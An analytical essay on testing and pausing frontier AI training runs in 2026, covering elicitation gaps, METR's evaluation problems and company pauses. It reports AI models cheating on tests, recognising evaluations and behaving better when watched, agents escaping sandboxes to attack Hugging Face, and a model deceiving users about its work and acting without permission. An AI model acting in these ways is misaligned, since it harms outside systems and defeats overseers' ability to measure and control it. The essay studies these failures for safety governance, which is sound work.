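Microsoft's pretraining run for MAI-2 lasted 38 days. A two-week test started on day 28 of such a run would end on day 42, after pretraining had finished. The developer therefore has to pause the run for any thorough test in the first four weeks, or rely on quick automated tests.

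New models also arrive quickly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its capacity is limited, so it may not measure a public model until some time after release, or may not measure it at all.

Developers can't yet rely on AI to write new tests either. In November 2026, METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

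### Two scores for one model on one day

Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use, can change a score as much as a new generation of models does. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the test's maker, ARC Prize, gives two sets of results for the model.

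| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two setups differ in what information the model retains. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra retained only the notes it wrote. In the other, it kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed long conversations so that the model didn't have to rely on its notes.

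OpenAI had already explained why this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official setup of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. It also lost the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so the official test measured a weaker system than the one OpenAI's customers used.

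A grader who wanted to know whether Astra was more capable than Sol should have compared their scores in the standard setup, which were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different setup. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this comparison.

A grader choosing controls needed the higher figure, because a thief or a customer would use the best setup available. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but scores on a hacking test could differ between setups in the same way. If the danger level had been 80%, Astra would have scored well below it in the standard setup and well above it in the other. A tester could not have found the higher score by paying for more reasoning in the standard setup. Astra did better with OpenAI's memory features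 and no reasoning effort than it did in the standard setup at maximum effort, and it cost less to run.

### What weak elicitation does to the buffer

The hypothetical 20-step hacking task used earlier shows how serious this can be for a developer. The warning level was 5% success and the danger level was 30%. Suppose a poor setup doubles the model's chance of an error at each step.

| Effective compute | Success with good elicitation | Success that testers measure |
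|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 16% | 2% |
| 64 | 31% | 9% |

With good elicitation, the test at 4 units gives the warning. With the poor setup, the measured score doesn't reach 5% until about 34 units, and the model becomes dangerous at about 60, so the buffer shrinks from a factor of 18 to less than 2. A developer who tests at every fourfold increase with this setup gets the first warning at 64 units, when the model is already past the danger level.

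The buffer shrinks so much because the error rate in this example falls slowly as compute grows. Offsetting a doubled error rate takes about ten times the compute. The same mistake in elicitation would use up less of the buffer for a skill that improves faster.

### A test that gave no usable number

Sometimes a tester can't settle on a score at all. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its suite of software tasks, which it uses to estimate the 50% time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. By cheating, METR means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

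| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure would have put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. At one doubling every four months, the two figures are about a year and a half of progress apart.

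Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's skill, because the model may have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, which explains why the interval is so wide.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR relied on a forecast because the test did not produce a robust figure, even though hold points were supposed to make forecasts less important.

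Other models cheat too. Cheating rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

Time horizons are uncertain even when the model doesn't cheat. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error that size is a problem at a hold point, where the decision depends on one measurement of one model.

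Multiplying task length by a given factor doesn't add a fixed amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. A developer who set a warning level at 3 minutes and a danger level at 30 would have a much smaller buffer than the tenfold difference suggests.

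Tests can also overstate what a model can do in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on internal use that models manage much shorter tasks in real, messy work than benchmarks imply. If he is right, some grades based on benchmarks will be too high, which is expensive but safer than grades that are too low. His argument is less reassuring about hacking, because a program can often check whether an attack worked and the attacker can try again.

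### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's conduct is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a December post that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests. A new generation may therefore recognise a test environment as artificial even if the previous one did not.

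Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of real tasks but always behaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 70% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 6% of tests. If its successor is just as prone to misbehave in real tasks but recognises 90% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in only 2% and may think the problem has nearly gone away.

The best evidence so far shows a bias in the other direction. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six followed the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being tested.

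A model's belief about the test's purpose made a large difference. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The study covered only six models, and its real cases matched the tests only approximately. But its results mean that a grader can't just assume that real conduct will be worse than the test result and add a margin.

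This sensitivity can also change from one version to the next. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) told two Claude models that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a test that worked on one model could mislead testers about the next version.

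Chinese models show the same pattern. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that Neo Research studied.

OpenAI says that when a model recognizes it is being tested, developers can either overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave in real use. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence on its own. Sol's bad behavior was at least easy to see, and METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far less of it, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

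These studies are about conduct, and none shows a model hiding a dangerous skill, but the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a model with a low score underperformed on purpose. Passing a test of hacking skill is more trustworthy evidence than failing one, because a model can't fake a working attack in a properly secured test but can fail for many reasons.

### What developers can do about it

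One answer is to use a larger buffer. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered both the current model and what OpenAI might reach with about six more months of development. The same approach at a hold point would mean setting the warning level low enough to cover the likely error in the test. This helps if the size of the error is known. In the hacking example, the developer would need about ten times more buffer, but nobody could have worked that out without also testing with better elicitation. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that the error can be large, and developers have no comparable set of measurements for dangerous skills to help them choose a buffer.

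Outside testers have a better record, at least when they get deep access. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's eleven-week assessment cast doubt on this, putting the overall speed-up at about that level.

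Eleven weeks is far too long for a hold point in a run that lasts a month or two. Independence also doesn't make testers better at drawing out what a model can do, and ARC Prize's official setup made Sol look much weaker than OpenAI's did. Outside testers need the developer's help to get the most out of a model, which is why OpenAI gave METR a guide to its own testing setup. They also need the freedom to publish, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on Sol, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

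OpenAI also tests conduct with AI agents that use a large amount of compute to search for misbehaviour. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. These audits can reveal problems that a fixed test misses, but they don't measure how often the problems occur in real use.

Measures that take little compute and run throughout training have the most quantitative evidence behind them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tracking loss on scientific or technical text, automated benchmarks, and partial credit on hard tasks, then starting a full test when one of them departs from its usual pattern. Hu and colleagues' forecasts from the first fifth of a run show that such signals can be informative. Loss on a fixed text is also much less sensitive than an agent-task score to the model's tools and to cues about what the tester wants.

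But that evidence comes from ordinary skills. OpenAI's loss figures did not predict which abilities would appear, and the Forum accepts that nobody can yet reliably infer a real-world capability from a benchmark gain. A developer can use these measures to decide to run a full test earlier, but steady results are a poor reason to cancel one. The Forum recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores as well as jumps, because a low score may mean that the test setup is broken or the model is deliberately underperforming.

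## Whether developers have stopped and re-planned in time

A hold point is useful only if the developer stops when it should, before the model has done any harm. The first real record of how developers behave comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused, postponed or cancelled work on frontier models. These were the main cases:

| Work affected | What prompted the stop | Kind of stop | Length |
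|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL on models meant for release, August | The attack on Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking skill | Response to an incident and to test results | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run, August | The same | Hold point added before the run | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, September | A model in training reached the internet | Response to an incident | 11 days |
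| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | More deception than in GPT-6 Astra | Tests before release | Permanent for that version |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November | The company wanted better security and alignment first | Hold point added before the run | At least six weeks |

An incident at least partly prompted three of the five.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, during an internal test of hacking skill, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release, about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, or copies of the model working on their own, joined the attack.

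OpenAI had a warning six days before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal service that its agents were misusing failed on 4 July, and staff began treating the failure as a security incident the next day, 日本時事新聞 reports. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after it ended.

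A safety review before release would not have helped, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model. A hold point might not have helped either, because the model still works when training pauses. Testers have to let it attack something to find out how well it can hack, so the test is itself hazardous, and the developer needs to grade its hazards before starting.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have given staff time to shut the agents down. But OpenAI had already studied this incident before the replay, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of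 attack. Staff would also have needed to respond to the alert better than they did to the service failure of 4 July.

### The August pauses

OpenAI had a second reason to stop in August. Tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability, so on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development at that level. Of the 2026 cases, this came closest to an if-then commitment working as intended, and OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the result.

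On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week RL pause and the hold on its largest planned run. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said the measures were not solely a response to the breach. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the test results alone would have been enough to stop the training.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had stopped running frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each project before letting it resume. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing access rights and applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL. It also began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dated from 2023. This is re-planning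 in the chemists' sense, because OpenAI revised both the controls and the analysis behind them.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the hold on the largest run ended on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. In its August statement, OpenAI listed what it wanted to learn from smaller runs during the hold, but it did not set a score or rate of misbehaviour that would allow the large run to start, so it is hard to judge how demanding the hold was. OpenAI also had to use the smaller runs to predict how a model would behave in a larger one, and the scaling studies that predict exam and mathematics scores offer no method for that.

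After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

### Eleven days in September

The August changes did not close every gap. On 20 September, this time during training itself, an agent working on an information-search task found a way past OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

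The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, half the 30 minutes OpenAI had aimed for in August, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But 日本時事新聞 reports that staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours, while the August rules gave them 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The agent only asked a chatbot questions, but a model trying to do damage could have done a lot in that time.

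OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, so that one faulty setting alone could no longer let a model out.

It has also built a system called Control Room, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop producing output. Control Room shortens the time between the decision to stop and the stop, so it would have saved little of the delay in September if most of that delay came from people working out what was happening.

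### A release that failed its tests

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, with no known incident prompting the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, sometimes being dishonest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview, notes that GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month.

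OpenAI hopes to run further RL on the same base model and build later GPT-6 models from it. In effect, the company is returning to an earlier point in training and redoing the later stages.

The case shows a weakness in grading a run by capability alone. Before training, a developer could have assumed that GPT-6.1 Astra would be at least as capable as its predecessor and given it at least the same grade. That grade would not have indicated that the new model would be less honest, which OpenAI discovered by testing it.

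OpenAI cancelled the model in time to keep it from the public. But Sam Altman described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that deceives its customers is a poor product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel it. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers wanted.

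### A delay before the run

Anthropic's delay is the only one of the five that put off pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as explaining that the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it then had. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

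Anthropic judged in advance that the run needed stronger controls and postponed the work until those controls were ready, much as a chemist would with a high-hazard procedure. It didn't need to predict which dangerous skill the model would acquire.

The company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

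Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

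The best evidence that the delay is real comes from the same blog. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month. The company would face legal risk if that statement were false. The prospectus doesn't show that the security work was finished, or even that six weeks is long enough to do it.

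### Safety cases for RL runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September describe a more regular procedure for producing the written safety evidence that it wants before any frontier RL run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and Mowshowitz describe the main steps:

- Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for loopholes, and the scoring penalises models that exploit them.
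- Testers track how often the model recognises a test, with limits beyond which the run can't continue.
- Red teams use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the isolation around the model, once a safety analysis has cleared them to do so.
- The developer keeps records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.
- Staff record dissent and hold pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and work out why.
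- The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have to approve the run.
- A live monitoring system alerts someone on call and can pause an affected run automatically.

All three leaders have to approve the run, so any one of them can block it. Mowshowitz would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management. The automatic pause addresses the slowest part of the September response, as long as engineers set it to act without waiting for someone to understand the alert.

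The checkpoint attacks are a sensible response to the July incident because a sandbox that contained the previous model may not contain the next one, and the most relevant attacker is the model in training. A developer can use the same hold point to measure the model's hacking skill and check whether the sandbox can still contain it.

The guidelines cover only RL, so a developer could follow all of them and still pretrain a model without adequate protection against theft. The lack of such protection was Anthropic's main reason for waiting. Mowshowitz also objects that the guidelines don't count an escape attempt as an incident when safeguards block it or the model gives up, even though these failed attempts are a developer's earliest warnings.

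OpenAI admits that "emergent complexity" limits how rigorous such safety cases can be, which partly concedes the argument that hazards can't be graded in advance because capabilities are unpredictable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case normally concerns whether a system is safe to deploy. A safety case for training has to cover a model that will change during the run in ways its developer can't list. It is easier to gather evidence that isolation and monitoring work, because engineers can test both on the current checkpoint. But the developer has to renew that evidence during the run, because it goes out of date as the model improves.

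### Reviews between stages

On 18 November, OpenAI described a further set of hold points. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and research in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring |
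| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers, investigation of misuse afterwards |

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls in the research stage. The models haven't finished their safety training, researchers sometimes use far larger setups than customers do (10,000 agents worked on one mathematical problem), and models take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. All three apply before the company has a finished model to grade.

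Before a model leaves isolation, testers look for specific failures, such as bypassing security limits. They also replay records of the company's real programming work to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI had introduced a similar test in the summer, when it made alignment evaluations compulsory before wider internal use of Astra, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

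These reviews are timed to changes in a model's access. That makes sense for reviewing conduct, since a model has much more opportunity to do harm once it can access the company's code and messages, even if its skills haven't changed. But a long training run takes place entirely within the research stage, so a dangerous capability could appear and grow for weeks without triggering a review. Developers therefore still need tests during the run.

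### What a pause costs

Competition gives developers strong reasons not to stop. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If models' time horizons double every four months, a competitor's would grow by about 27% in six weeks. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's pause weakened its competitive position, and that the company didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

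Company policies allow for this competitive pressure. Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause in the version of its policy that took effect in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

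The November delay doesn't contradict Anthropic's new policy. In September, Mowshowitz judged that the company had a clear lead among the most capable models and could wait, so the delay doesn't show what a developer would do when it is behind. OpenAI's September pause is somewhat better evidence of that, because by his account OpenAI had fallen behind. But OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure after its incidents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development.

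The delay didn't obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. WPXI reports that its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches cautions that funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining several share indexes, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors reacted to the essay. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell.

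People outside the company may bear the harm if training continues. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Sean Heelan argues that OpenAI assumes its reinforcement learning (RL) must go ahead and tries to minimise incidents, whereas the public expects a guarantee of no interference before RL begins. Mowshowitz thinks some expected damage might be acceptable if the company could pay for all of it, but not if it could be unlimited.

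Stopping would be easier if companies agreed to it together. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called in September for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Competition law may complicate private agreements to hold back products, which is one reason companies might prefer a legal requirement.

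### Amodei's proposals for legislation

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for such a law. He rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and La Nación give the details:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of training an advanced model or using it internally, as well as those of releasing it.
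- Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models and could block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with the same kind of access as employees.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

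The first and last would go well beyond the EU and California rules, which let a developer start a run without permission. They also extend Anthropic's earlier position. In June, Anthropic asked in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* for government power to block or deter the deployment of a dangerous model. Because that power would begin at deployment, it would not cover harm during training, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

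The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model before it speeds up development of the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has already begun a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier. Work on alignment and security is exempt.

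Two weeks is enough for the quicker capability tests but far too short for a study like METR's at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks and would fit into 90 days but not 60. The longer wait would also change the research itself. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one a month. At that pace, it would have trained two or three newer models before it could use the first one to improve capabilities.

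Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, still considers the proposed waits too short and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

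Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but says the only federal bill the company has supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's September essay, arguing that his company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, made the opposite complaint, that November's plan would give regulators too much power and let the leading companies write rules that keep others out. His objection about keeping others out is weaker if the rules apply only to the few companies at the frontier, as OpenAI also recommends.

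Enforcement is a more practical difficulty. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but can't see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't satisfy with an empty report. He also says that evaluators inside the companies aren't yet getting the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's potential dangers, so companies could carry on dangerously with official approval. The objection is strongest against a law that makes the regulator prove a planned model dangerous before blocking it. A law could instead require the developer to show that isolation, monitoring and security were adequate before each stage of training.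 The regulator would then have to predict less about the model, but would still have to judge the safeguards. OpenAI misjudged its own safeguards in July, and again in September after a month of strengthening them.
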